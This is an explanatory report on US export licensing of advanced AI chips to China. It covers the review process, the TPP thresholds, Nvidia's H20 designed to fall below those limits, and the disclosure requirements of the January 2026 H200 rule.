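# Export Licensing of Advanced Chips: Disclosure of End Users and Technical Specifications

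## How an export licence for a chip works

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular good to a particular recipient abroad. Governments have long required licences for weapons and for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 the United States extended the requirement to the most powerful computing chips bound for China. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design most of these chips, which are used to train and run large AI models.

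Some of these sales are now allowed only with a licence, which officials grant or refuse case by case. The exporter files an application stating who will use the chips and exactly what the chips can do. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides on applications and also writes the rules it applies.

### The statute and the regulations

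BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act, which President Trump signed on August 13, 2018, as part of that year's defence authorisation act. The Act covers exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers between parties within a foreign country. It lets the government list controlled goods and forbid anyone to move them without authorisation. The detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

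The Act frees the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and invite comments, so it can change chip rules without advance notice. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened a path for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, appeared in the Federal Register on January 15, 2026 and took effect the same day.

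BIS has less freedom over individual licences. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, which contains the 2018 Act, requires BIS to involve other agencies in its decisions, tell applicants why it refuses them, and charge no fee. BIS must also refuse any export, even to a harmless buyer, that would significantly harm the US defence industrial base, for instance by reducing the supply of an American-made item that the Department of Defense is likely to buy.

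### The licence requirement and the review policy

An exporter can need a licence because of the item, the destination, or the end user and end use.

Whether an item needs a licence depends partly on its entry in the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced computing chips fall under ECCN 3A090. Destination matters because BIS sorts countries into groups and applies many entries only to certain groups. The most important group for chips is Country Group D:5, which, as the law firm Thompson Hine's *President Trump Signs Law Requiring Annual Report on Export Licenses* (2025) explains, contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The chip rules usually add Macau. End use and end user matter too, because a good that could otherwise be exported without a licence needs one if the exporter knows that it will go into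 a missile programme, for example, or if the buyer is on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations that the government considers a security or foreign policy risk. A shipment can need a licence on several of these grounds at once.

All of this settles only whether the exporter must apply. How BIS leans once the application arrives is a separate matter, the review policy, and it comes in three main versions:

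- Under a policy of approval, BIS grants the licence unless it finds a specific reason to refuse. The EAR have long applied this policy to goods that BIS controls for national security reasons when they go to countries outside Country Group D:1, a group that includes China and Russia. BIS refuses only if it sees a significant risk of diversion to a D:1 country.

- Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant overcomes a stated leaning against the sale. An application to send Nvidia's B200, a generation newer than the H200, to a buyer in China meets this policy.

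- Under case-by-case review, BIS has no stated leaning and decides on the facts of the application. Since January 2026 this has been the policy for exports of the H200 and comparable or weaker chips from the United States to end users in China or Macau, provided that the applicant makes nine certifications about the sale.

Under the January 2026 rule, every H200 bound for China still needs a licence, but applicants have a better chance of getting one. The Bureau of Industry and Security forecast 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when the policy does not favour refusal.

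The review policy also depends on the route. An H200 shipped from the United States to a company in Shanghai gets case-by-case review. Shipping the same chip to the same company from a warehouse in Singapore is a reexport, so the presumption of denial applies. The presumption also applies if the chip goes from the United States to the Shanghai company's subsidiary in Malaysia, because the rule depends on where the ultimate parent is headquartered.

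### Classifying the chip

Suppose an American exporter wants to send 10,000 H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai. The exporter first classifies the chip. If the exporter is unsure of the classification, it can ask BIS, which has 14 days to answer.

For ECCN 3A090 the main measure is total processing performance (TPP). In the version of the entry that BIS published in the Federal Register (2025), a data-centre chip falls into the top tier, 3A090.a, if its TPP is 4,800 or more. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls there if it packs that performance into a small enough area of silicon: TPP divided by die area in square millimetres, the "performance density", must reach 5.92. A lower tier, 3A090.b, catches chips somewhat below these lines. The formula is:

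TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The factor of 2 reflects the industry's practice of counting each of these as two operations, so twice MacTOPS is the speed that makers print on their data sheets as TOPS or TFLOPS. TPP is that speed multiplied by the number of bits in the inputs.

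Multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. Chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so a raw count of operations would overstate the performance of a chip rated at 8 bits relative to one rated at 16. For example, 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second and 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result is used. If it has several processing units, their TPPs are added together.

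Many chips can process "sparse" data faster by skipping multiplications by zero, and makers like to quote this higher speed. TPP must be calculated from the dense figure, which is the speed without this shortcut.

For the H200, NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a footnote on the data sheet from NVIDIA (2023) marks that figure as "with sparsity". The dense figure is half as large. AMD prints both for its competing MI325X, 1,307.4 dense and 2,614.9 sparse, which shows the factor of two directly. The sums are then short:

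H200: 1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5, and 989.5 × 16 = 15,832

MI325X: 1,307.4 × 16 = 20,918

The 8-bit figures give the same results to within a point. AMD's *Supercharging AI and HPC* lists the H200's dense speed as 989.4, a rounding difference that changes its TPP by less than two. Skipping the halving is a more serious error. It would give the H200 a TPP of 31,664, far above the 21,000 ceiling for case-by-case review, and the exporter would wrongly conclude that the presumption of denial applied.

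The January 2026 rule pairs that ceiling with a limit on total DRAM bandwidth, the rate in gigabytes per second at which the chip exchanges data with its memory chips. Applicants must also state the interconnect bandwidth, which is the combined two-way transfer rate over all the chip's inputs and outputs, leaving out traffic to other chips in the same package. It governs how well many chips work together on one job. The rule sets no limit on it. Adding up the links on the two data sheets gives these figures:

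| | H200 | MI325X | Limit for case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 20,918 | below 21,000 |
| Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | 4,800 | 6,000 | below 6,500 |
| Interconnect bandwidth (GB/s) | about 1,028 | about 1,024 | none |

Both chips are far above the 4,800 TPP at which the top tier of 3A090 begins, so both need a licence for China. The MI325X is only 0.4 per cent below the upper limit, and the rule names both chips as examples, which suggests that BIS set the limit to fit products already on sale. The B200, with 8,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, is well outside the limits.

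The H200 shows why BIS wants a memory figure as well as TPP. It has the same rated arithmetic speed as its predecessor, the H100, so TPP alone can't distinguish the two chips, but it has 1.4 times the memory bandwidth and nearly twice the memory. NVIDIA reports that the H200 runs Llama 2 70B, a large language model, up to 1.9 times as fast. NVIDIA ran this test itself and had the H200 handle 32 requests at a time against the H100's eight, but handling more requests at once is a benefit of larger memory.

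### Naming the parties and filing

Next the exporter names the parties to the transaction. The form has separate places for the purchaser, the intermediate consignee, the ultimate consignee and the end user, and the EAR define each role. The purchaser is the party abroad that contracts to buy the goods. An intermediate consignee, such as a freight agent, handles them on the way. The ultimate consignee is the party abroad that finally receives them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General instructions for license applications* (2011) defines the end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" them. One company may fill several of these roles, but a forwarding agent cannot be the ultimate consignee or the end user.

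In the Shanghai example, the cloud company is both the ultimate consignee and the end user. Its customers are remote end users, who rent the chips over a network and never take delivery. They fit none of the four roles, so BIS had to write a separate requirement in 2026 to get their names.

The application must also state the shipment's total TPP. According to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, a site that republishes trade rules, the applicant adds up the TPP of every chip, so 10,000 H200s come to 158,320,000. BIS may also ask for supporting documents about the foreign parties. The purchaser or the ultimate consignee signs some of these, and a foreign government issues others, such as the end-user statement that China's Ministry of Commerce provides for certain goods.

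Applicants submit all this through SNAP-R, the BIS electronic filing system, which also lets them track the status of a case, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *SNAP-R Legacy Site to Be Decommissioned June 30* (2025). The official estimate for filling in the general form is 29.7 minutes, which is unlikely to include the time it takes to find out who a cloud company's customers are.

### Review by four departments

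*Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, part 750 of the EAR, sets the timetable for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Within nine days of registering an application, BIS must check the classification, ask for anything missing, and either decide the case itself or refer it to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy.

All three may review any application, though each has its own concerns. Energy looks mainly at nuclear proliferation. Defense and State both cover goods that BIS controls for "regional stability", the main reason for control on ECCN 3A090, so chip applications are squarely their business. (The regulation still gives a seat to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which the State Department absorbed in 1999.)

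Each agency has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. One that wants a denial must give reasons and cite both the statute and the regulation behind them. If it sends no properly supported recommendation in time, the regulation treats it as having no objection. When the agencies disagree, the case climbs a ladder of committees:

| Stage | Who acts | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|
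| First check and referral | BIS | 9 |
| Recommendations | State, Defense, Energy | 30 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, after hearing the agencies | 14 |
| Appeal | Any agency that disagrees | 5 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 |
| Appeal | Head of a dissenting agency | 5 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote | 11 |
| Appeal to the President | Head of a dissenting agency | 5 |

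The stages add up to 90 days, the limit for BIS to resolve an application or send it to the President. Only an official in a Senate-confirmed post can escalate a case from the Operating Committee to the Advisory Committee, and the Secretary of Commerce chairs the board above that. An agency that opposes a chip sale has to object in writing early, and then needs increasingly senior officials to pursue the objection at each stage.

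The 90-day count can take much longer in calendar time because it stops while the applicant answers questions or negotiates conditions, and while the US government seeks assurances from a foreign government. It can also stop for a pre-licence check, in which officials try to confirm that the recipient exists, is reliable, and matches the description in the application. If the end user or its government prevents the check, BIS considers that in its decision. Congress also set a 30-day goal for most cases, but only as a non-binding "sense of Congress", and short staffing at BIS can cause further delays.

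### The decision

BIS can approve the application as submitted or with conditions. It can also return the application without action, typically because information is missing that BIS could not obtain. The exporter may reapply, but the review period starts over.

A refusal takes longer to become final. BIS first tells the applicant by letter that it intends to deny the licence, and gives the legal basis and any changes that might alter the outcome. The applicant has 20 days to respond. The denial becomes final on the 45th day after the letter unless BIS tells the applicant otherwise by then, and the applicant then has another 45 days to appeal.

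An approved licence covers only the items, end uses and parties in the application, and the exporter must tell the foreign parties which conditions apply to them. Minor changes, such as a lower price, need no further permission, but larger changes require a replacement licence. BIS can revoke a licence without notice. If the applicant lied or hid a material fact, the licence is void from the day it was issued, which makes any shipments already made under it unlawful. A licence does not oblige anyone to ship, so the number of chips approved can differ widely from the number that arrive.

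### Who will use it, and what it can do

Neither a chip's specifications nor the customer's identity is enough on its own to assess an export. An H200 performs the same in a university as in a weapons laboratory, so its data sheet doesn't show where it will be used. The same Chinese internet company, with no military ties, might order a few hundred old chips to run a shopping site or 100,000 H200s to train a model that rivals the best American ones.

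Nvidia sells an air-cooled version of the H200, the H200 NVL, whose data-sheet speed gives a TPP of 13,368, about 16 per cent below the standard H200. A licence for "H200s" without performance figures would therefore not show how much computing power was being exported.

A chip's technical specifications are also much easier to check than its end user. Its performance is fixed before it leaves, and a laboratory can measure it. The January 2026 rule requires independent testing in the United States before export. Information about the end user is partly a forecast. The named company may be genuine and its plans honest on the day of the application, but a year later it may have resold the servers, rented them to someone else, or changed owners. Officials can visit the company, but they cannot measure its intentions. It is therefore reasonable to trust the technical information in an application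 much more than the information about the end user, even though the most serious security concerns, such as military use, relate to the end user.

### Who may see an application

Outsiders can rarely check either half, because the 2018 Act keeps licensing files secret. Its confidentiality clause requires the government to withhold the application, the licence, the decision and related information, even from requests under the Freedom of Information Act. The Secretary of Commerce may release this material after finding that doing so is in the national interest. Companies have a stake in the secrecy because applications contain their customers, quantities and prices. As a result, the public generally learns who received which chips only if a company or an official chooses to disclose it.

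BIS must give Congress licensing information, including applications, when the chairman or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction requests it. The committee and its members may not disclose material that a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. The minority can therefore obtain the records but will normally need votes from the majority to make them public.

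The U.S. *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) requires a yearly report to one committee in each chamber of Congress. For each application it covers, the report must give the applicant, the item, the end user and its location, the estimated value, the decision and the results of any end-use checks. Only the aggregate statistics are exempt from the secrecy rule. *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*, by the law firm Akin, notes that the committees could already request all of this information but will now receive it without asking.

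The yearly report also has a gap for H200 sales. It covers only recipients in Country Group D:5 that are on the Entity List or a similar list of military end users. Applicants for case-by-case review must certify that no party to the sale is on the Entity List and that the chips are not for a military end user. If those certifications are true, the report excludes the H200 sales that BIS approves under the January 2026 rule, and a committee that wants to see them must still request them.

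## The H20: a chip built to fall below the technical limits

The H20 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market in late 2023. Nvidia kept the chip's computing power just below the level at which US rules required a licence, so until April 2025 it could sell H20s to Chinese internet companies without applying to BIS. Whether a sale needed a licence depended almost entirely on the chip's technical specifications rather than on the buyer.

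### The October 2022 limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created ECCN 3A090 with two limits. A chip needed a licence for China only if it reached both:

- computing power of 4,800, on the measure that BIS now calls TPP
- a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second, added up over all the chip's inputs and outputs

The transfer rate matters in training large AI models because thousands of chips must keep exchanging results. BIS did not count traffic between a chip and its working memory towards this rate, so memory bandwidth did not affect whether a chip needed a licence.

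The export controls applied only to chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could keep most of the computing power and slow the links. It did this with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100. The A800's links ran at 400 gigabytes per second, according to the hardware site Guru3D.

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained a strong model, V3, on H800 chips despite their slower links. It reports using 2,048 of them for under two months. Chinese firms could buy the H800 freely for nearly seven months in 2023, according to *The H20 Problem*, an April 2025 paper by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter chip controls.

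### The October 2023 limits

A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that some chips below its limits were "nearly comparable" to the controlled ones for training AI models. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore removed the transfer-rate limit, which Nvidia had designed around, as Georgetown University's CSET points out. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 now needed a licence for China, whatever its transfer rate, and applications faced a presumption of denial. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market* lists the A800 and H800 among the chips that Nvidia could no longer sell there without a licence.

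A limit on TPP alone would have been easy to evade by selling more, smaller chips. BIS therefore also limited performance density, which is TPP per square millimetre of silicon. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 on a die of a little over 800 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. If Nvidia had cut that design into quarters, each piece would have had a TPP of 3,958, below the limit of 4,800. But each piece would also have had a quarter of the area, so its density would still have been about 19. The 2023 rule set the density limit at 5.92, so the quarters would have needed licences too.

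BIS also created a lower tier, 3A090.b, for weaker data-centre chips that a buyer with enough money could still combine to train large models. Exporters could ship these to China without a licence if they notified BIS first, the agencies raised no objection within 25 days, and the chips were not for a military end user. Exporters of chips below both tiers needed neither a licence nor a notice, but they still had to file the electronic declaration required for any listed item shipped to China, and could not knowingly supply a Chinese supercomputer.

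### The H20's figures

According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, the H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 296 trillion at 8 bits. Both give the same result:

148 × 16 = 2,368

296 × 8 = 2,368

3DTested's *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant H20 GPU for China has been delayed* lists the same TPP and a performance density of 2.9. Set against the four tests in the 2023 rule, the H20 comes out like this:

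| Tier | TPP | Performance density | Why the H20 falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any | TPP is 2,368 |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | density is 2.9 |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | TPP is 32 points too low |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | density is 2.9 |

The two figures imply a die of about 817 square millimetres. It is that large because Nvidia built the H20 on the same silicon as the H100 and switched much of it off. A benchmark entry reported by Wccftech shows 78 of the design's 144 processor blocks in use. The idle silicon still counts towards the die's area, so it helped keep the performance density down.

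Nvidia could hardly have raised the H20's TPP without making the chip subject to controls. On a die of that size, the density limit of 3.2 would have allowed a TPP of about 2,600, so the limit of 2,400 applied first. To go above 2,400 and stay uncontrolled, the chip would have needed a density under 1.6, which requires a die of more than 1,500 square millimetres.

Nvidia prepared two smaller chips for China at the same time, each just under a different limit. The L20 had a density of 3.13 against the limit of 3.2, and the L2 had a TPP of 1,544 against the limit of 1,600. Nvidia almost certainly designed all three chips to fall below the limits. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line". They wrote this on November 9, 2023, 23 days after BIS announced the rule, when Nvidia already had samples.

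### Why memory bandwidth matters

The H20 has 85 per cent less computing power than the H100, but its memory is faster and larger. Tom's Hardware lists 4.0 terabytes per second for the H20 against 3.35 for the H100, and 96 gigabytes against 80. The H20's links to other chips run at 900 gigabytes per second, more than twice the speed of the A800's. The 2023 rule did not count memory speed, memory size or the speed of links between chips.

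Memory bandwidth matters most for inference, which means running a trained model. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read all of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and do roughly two operations with each weight.

Take a model with 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes in all, answering a single user:

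| For each token | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to read the weights | 17.5 ms | 20.9 ms |
| Time for the arithmetic | 0.5 ms | 0.07 ms |

Both chips spend far longer reading from memory than doing arithmetic, so the H100's extra computing power is almost entirely unused. The H20 generates about 57 tokens a second and the H100 about 48. This 19 per cent advantage matches the H20's advantage in memory bandwidth, and it is close to the "over 20%" that Patel and colleagues reported for the H20 at inference.

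The H20's advantage shrinks and then reverses as the number of users grows. A chip can read the weights once to serve many users at the same time, but each user adds arithmetic. In this example, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users, and the H100 at nearly 300. Long conversations favor the H20, because the chip must also read each user's text from memory. Tom's Hardware puts the H20 at 3.3 to 6.69 times slower than the H100 in AI work, and the upper figure is just the ratio of the two chips' TPPs.

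The H20 beats the H100 at inference on some workloads but does much worse on others, so the common claim that it is better at inference is too broad. It was still much more useful than its TPP suggested, and it became more so after BIS wrote the limits. IFP argues that inference, once marginal to building advanced models, is now central because developers use it to generate training data and to let models reason at length before they answer.

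### The April 2025 letter

On April 9, 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, or to companies with a Chinese parent. Five days later the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed the requirement in its *Form 8-K* (2025), which states that it also covers any other chip matching the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Nellis and Freifeld reported for Reuters, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, that the Commerce Department had confirmed AMD's MI308 also needed a licence.

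BIS can impose such a requirement on a single company through an "is informed" letter, without publishing a rule. This letter did not use TPP and in effect made the H20's own memory and link speeds the new limit. It also removed an inconsistency in BIS's controls, which since December 2024 had covered the kind of high-bandwidth memory in the H20 only when a company sold it separately.

The government's stated reason was the risk that H20s would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. US rules define a supercomputer as a system that reaches 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision (200 thousand trillion operations a second) within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s reach that speed and fit in roughly 15,300 cubic feet. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered $16 billion worth, or about 1.3 million chips at $12,000 each. To stay within the rule, the companies would have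 had to split the chips among nearly 500 clusters.

That is a strong reason to expect violations, though it doesn't prove any. IFP's evidence of a past breach is weaker. A public code repository suggests that Tencent used H20s for its Hunyuan-Large model, and training the model on fewer than 2,700 H20s would have taken four to nine months. IFP infers that Tencent probably had a larger cluster, but concedes that the repository's instructions cover only fine-tuning, a later and smaller stage of training. The supercomputer rule also applies only if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, how the buyer will use the chips. Under a licence requirement, BIS did not have to show either.

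Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 inventory and purchase commitments. Nvidia (2025) later reported an actual charge of $4.5 billion and H20 sales of $4.6 billion in the same quarter.

### The reversal and the 15 per cent share

In July 2025 the administration told Nvidia and AMD that it would license the H20 and the MI308 after all. Fortune (2025) tied the change to a truce in the trade war with China. *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* (Becher) adds that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly linked it to Chinese shipments of rare-earth metals, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied hard for it. None of these reasons has much to do with the supercomputer risk the government cited in April.

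The government granted the first licences in August, for certain customers in China. Nvidia's quarterly filing, which Capital Brief quotes, describes an "expectation" among officials that the government would receive 15 per cent of the revenue from licensed H20 sales, but says the government had published no regulation to that effect. The filing lists litigation among the risks to Nvidia from any such request, according to investingLive's *Nvidia (NVDA) call now*.

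The legal objection is that a payment required for an export licence looks a lot like either a licence application fee, which the 2018 Act forbids BIS to charge, or a tax on exports, which the US Constitution forbids. The government could reply that Nvidia agreed to pay, but an agreement is not clearly voluntary when the government can refuse the licence.

Very little money was ever at stake, because the Chinese government discouraged purchases. As Becher recounts, Beijing reportedly warned companies that H20s might contain a back door giving the United States access to sensitive data, a claim Nvidia denied. In August Reuters reported that Nvidia had told suppliers to stop making the chip. In September China's internet regulator barred technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips.

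Nvidia had said it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October if the political problems eased. It sold about $50 million worth. According to TrendForce, its finance chief said large orders never came because of geopolitics and growing competition in China. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia reported about $60 million in total H20 revenue under the August licences. At $12,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 H20s, or 0.4 per cent of the 1.3 million on order before the letter. A 15 per cent share of that revenue would have been $9 million.

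### The dispute over the sales

Officials who favoured the sales wanted to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Lutnick called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth best chip" and wanted the United States to stay a step ahead of Chinese chipmakers "so they keep buying our chips". David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wanted to deny Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, a "giant market share".

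Jay Dawani, who runs the AI software company Lemurian Labs, told Becher that by his estimate about 75 per cent of the chips that train AI models in Chinese data centres run on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. He also put H20 shipments to China at over a million, five times the projected shipments of Huawei's new chip. Developers must rework software written for CUDA to switch to another platform, so each purchase of Nvidia chips makes another more likely.

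Opponents believed the H20 gave China computing power that it could not get elsewhere. IFP reported that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, had about 60 per cent of the H100's performance at inference, and that Huawei might have the parts to make only about a million 910Cs. It also argued that Nvidia could use the same factory capacity to make better chips for American buyers. John Moolenaar, a Republican congressman, warned that the sales could strengthen China's military.

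IFP described the 1.3 million H20s on order as more than six times the size of Colossus, the American company xAI's cluster of 200,000 H100s. That ratio is correct for the number of chips, but the two are almost exactly equal in total TPP, and the H20s have about eight times the memory bandwidth. The order would have given the three companies roughly as much computing power for training as Colossus, and far more capacity than Colossus for the kinds of inference limited by memory.

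Both sides' figures imply that Huawei could not make nearly enough chips in 2025 to meet Chinese demand. If so, Huawei would probably have sold everything it made whether or not Nvidia was in the market, and H20 sales would mainly have added to China's computing power. That favours the opponents in the short run. The case for selling is stronger over a longer period, when Huawei's output may depend on the revenue and developers it attracts now. But the dependence argument rests on how much H20 sales would slow Huawei down, which neither side estimated.

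Beijing's response complicates both positions. If Chinese officials discouraged purchases partly to protect domestic chipmakers, they took the threat of dependence seriously, as Lutnick did. But they also showed that they could tell companies to stop buying. A government desperate for computing power would not have turned away the H20 unless it expected to get something better.

### Moving the limit or asking about users

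A numerical limit let Nvidia work out in advance whether it needed a licence, and spared BIS from investigating thousands of buyers. But a designer could also see from the limit exactly what to give up and what to keep. In 2022 Nvidia gave up link speed and kept computing power, and in 2023 it did the reverse.

BIS can respond by moving the limit, but it has been slower than the designers. It took a year to deal with the A800 and H800, and about 17 months with the H20. Within weeks of the April 2025 letter, TweakTown's *NVIDIA rumored with even-more-cut-down H20 AI GPU for China* relayed a report that Nvidia was planning yet another version, with far less memory. Each added measure leaves designers less room, but it can also catch products that matter little for security. CSET notes that the 2023 limits covered some high-performance gaming chips.

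The other response is to ask who will use the chips, and for what. BIS could not have determined from the H20's data sheet whether the chips would be used in a supercomputer, because that depended on how many Tencent put in one building. Requiring a licence allowed BIS to consider the customer, but made the outcome less predictable than under a fixed limit. The January 2026 rule for the H200 combines both methods by capping TPP and memory bandwidth and requiring the applicant to vouch for the users.

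## What an applicant must disclose to sell the H200 to China

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would let Nvidia sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, with 25 per cent going to the US government. The same approach would apply to AMD, Intel and other American chipmakers, as Kapoor reported in *Trump says US will export Nvidia H200 chips to China* (2025). The offer left out Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, and the upcoming Rubin generation, but the H200 still has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20.

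BIS released the detailed terms on January 13, 2026, and they took effect two days later. An applicant that meets the nine requirements in paragraph (dd)(1) of a supplement to part 748 of the EAR gets case-by-case review. The requirements were still in force on May 17, 2026, according to BIS's *Part 748*.

### Which sales qualify

The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, exported from the United States to end users in China or Macau.

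AMD's MI325X is below the TPP limit by 82 points. AMD's data sheet lists a peak clock speed of 2,100 megahertz, and TPP rises in proportion to clock speed, so the chip would not have qualified if it ran about 8 megahertz faster.

In its summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security adds that the chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule was published. The amended regulation does not repeat that date, but it has a similar effect because it caps volume at half of a chip's American sales. A chip with no American sales has a cap of zero, so Nvidia can't use this route for a new chip built only for China, as the H20 was.

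Transfers inside China stay under the presumption of denial, as do reexports and sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad. If the cloud company in Shanghai later wants to resell its H200s to a firm in Shenzhen, it needs a new licence, which BIS will lean towards refusing. In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire says the limit on Chinese-owned data centres abroad stops Chinese firms from using American chips to compete with American cloud companies overseas. The drawback he sees is that every H200 they buy will be used inside China.

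### The nine requirements

Only a person in the United States can apply for a licence to export from the country. The Chinese buyer's information therefore reaches BIS through an American exporter, which must vouch for it.

| | What the applicant gives BIS | Who holds the information |
|---|---|---|
| (i) | US sales of the chip and five technical figures | The chip's maker |
| (ii) | Data showing no delay to US orders and no diversion of foundry capacity | The maker, its foundry and its other suppliers |
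| (iii) | Evidence that exports stay within 50 per cent of US sales | The maker and its US customers |
| (iv) | Confirmation that no military or listed party will get the chips or remote access to them | The buyer and its customers |
| (v) | A description of the buyer's KYC procedures | The buyer |
| (vi) | A list of remote end users from eight countries | The buyer |
| (vii) | Verification of limits on cloud services and model weights | The buyer and its cloud customers |
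| (viii) | A description of the buyer's physical security | The buyer |
| (ix) | Confirmation that a laboratory will test every shipment | The laboratory |

BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the relevant parts of these certifications by any method it considers appropriate. It may approve a sale before it has all the information, because an applicant can qualify for case-by-case review by committing to submit the certification before exporting the chips.

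### The chip and its American sales

Under item (i), the applicant reports how many units of the chip have gone to commercial customers in the United States for use there. It also reports the chip's TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, the capacity of the memory packaged with the chip, and peak power consumption at maximum TPP. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of packaged memory and consumes up to 700 watts, while the MI325X has 256 gigabytes and consumes 1,000 watts at peak.

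BIS can compare most of these figures with public data sheets and the laboratory's results. The applicant must also explain any change in the specifications since launch, which makes it harder to sell a faster chip under an old name. BIS gives no reason for asking about power, but the figure could help it judge an order. Ten thousand H200s draw up to 7 megawatts before cooling and other equipment, so a buyer whose building has a 3-megawatt supply is planning either to expand or to put some of the chips elsewhere.

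The number of American sales is harder to check. Nvidia knows whom it billed, but a server maker may have bought the chip and resold it to a data centre in another country. BIS could ask for invoices and compare them with customs records, but it would still depend on Nvidia's customers to show where the chips ended up.

### American orders and foundry capacity

In item (ii), the applicant makes two promises. First, it will not fill a Chinese order if doing so would cause "any delay" to an existing or new American order, allowing for normal lead times. The first promise covers all the applicant's advanced chips, so Nvidia would have to hold back an H200 shipment that would delay a Blackwell order. Second, the Chinese order will not take up foundry capacity that would otherwise go to similar or better chips for American users.

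*New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues that BIS has no reliable way to check an applicant's promises about delays or capacity. Most of the evidence on delays is in Nvidia's order book, and most of the evidence on capacity is with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the chips. An American customer whose order arrives late might complain, though it would have to connect the delay to a Chinese sale. A foundry has no such reason to report how it divided its capacity.

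The promise about capacity is also hard to make honestly. According to the Center for a New American Security's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), the H200 uses the same TSMC process and advanced packaging as Blackwell chips. TSMC's chief executive had described its advanced capacity as "about three times short" of demand. High-bandwidth memory was also scarce. SK Hynix, with about 60 per cent of the market, had sold its entire output through 2026, and Micron could meet only half to two thirds of its main customers' demand.

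An exporter could make the promise more easily for H200s already in its warehouse than for a new production run, because selling finished chips takes no new capacity. McGuire concludes that the rule would probably block most or all exports to China if applied faithfully, and that a loose reading would protect very little. He also doubts that the Commerce Department could prove an exporter had knowingly made a false certification.

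The promise about capacity covers only foundries, which make processors, so a memory shortage would matter mainly under the promise about delays. Neither promise protects buyers in allied countries. CNAS points out that an exporter could delay a Japanese order to fill a Chinese one and still comply.

### The 50 per cent cap

Item (iii) limits exports to China and Macau to half of what the maker has shipped for use in the United States. The regulation measures both sides in total TPP, and counts American shipments from the product's launch to the date of the application:

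TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × TPP shipped for US use since launch

CNAS estimates that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s by the end of 2025 and assumes that 85 per cent went to American users. The cap then works out as follows:

US chips: 2,000,000 × 0.85 = 1,700,000

US TPP: 1,700,000 × 15,832 = 26.91 billion

Cap: 26.91 billion ÷ 2 = 13.46 billion

Chips: 13.46 billion ÷ 15,832 = 850,000

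The Shanghai order for 10,000 H200s would use 1.2 per cent of that allowance. CNAS applies the same method to the MI325X. It estimates that chip's total sales at the equivalent of 97,000 H200s, which gives an additional allowance equivalent to about 41,000 H200s. The two allowances total roughly 890,000, which is the source of CNAS's figure of "almost 900,000".

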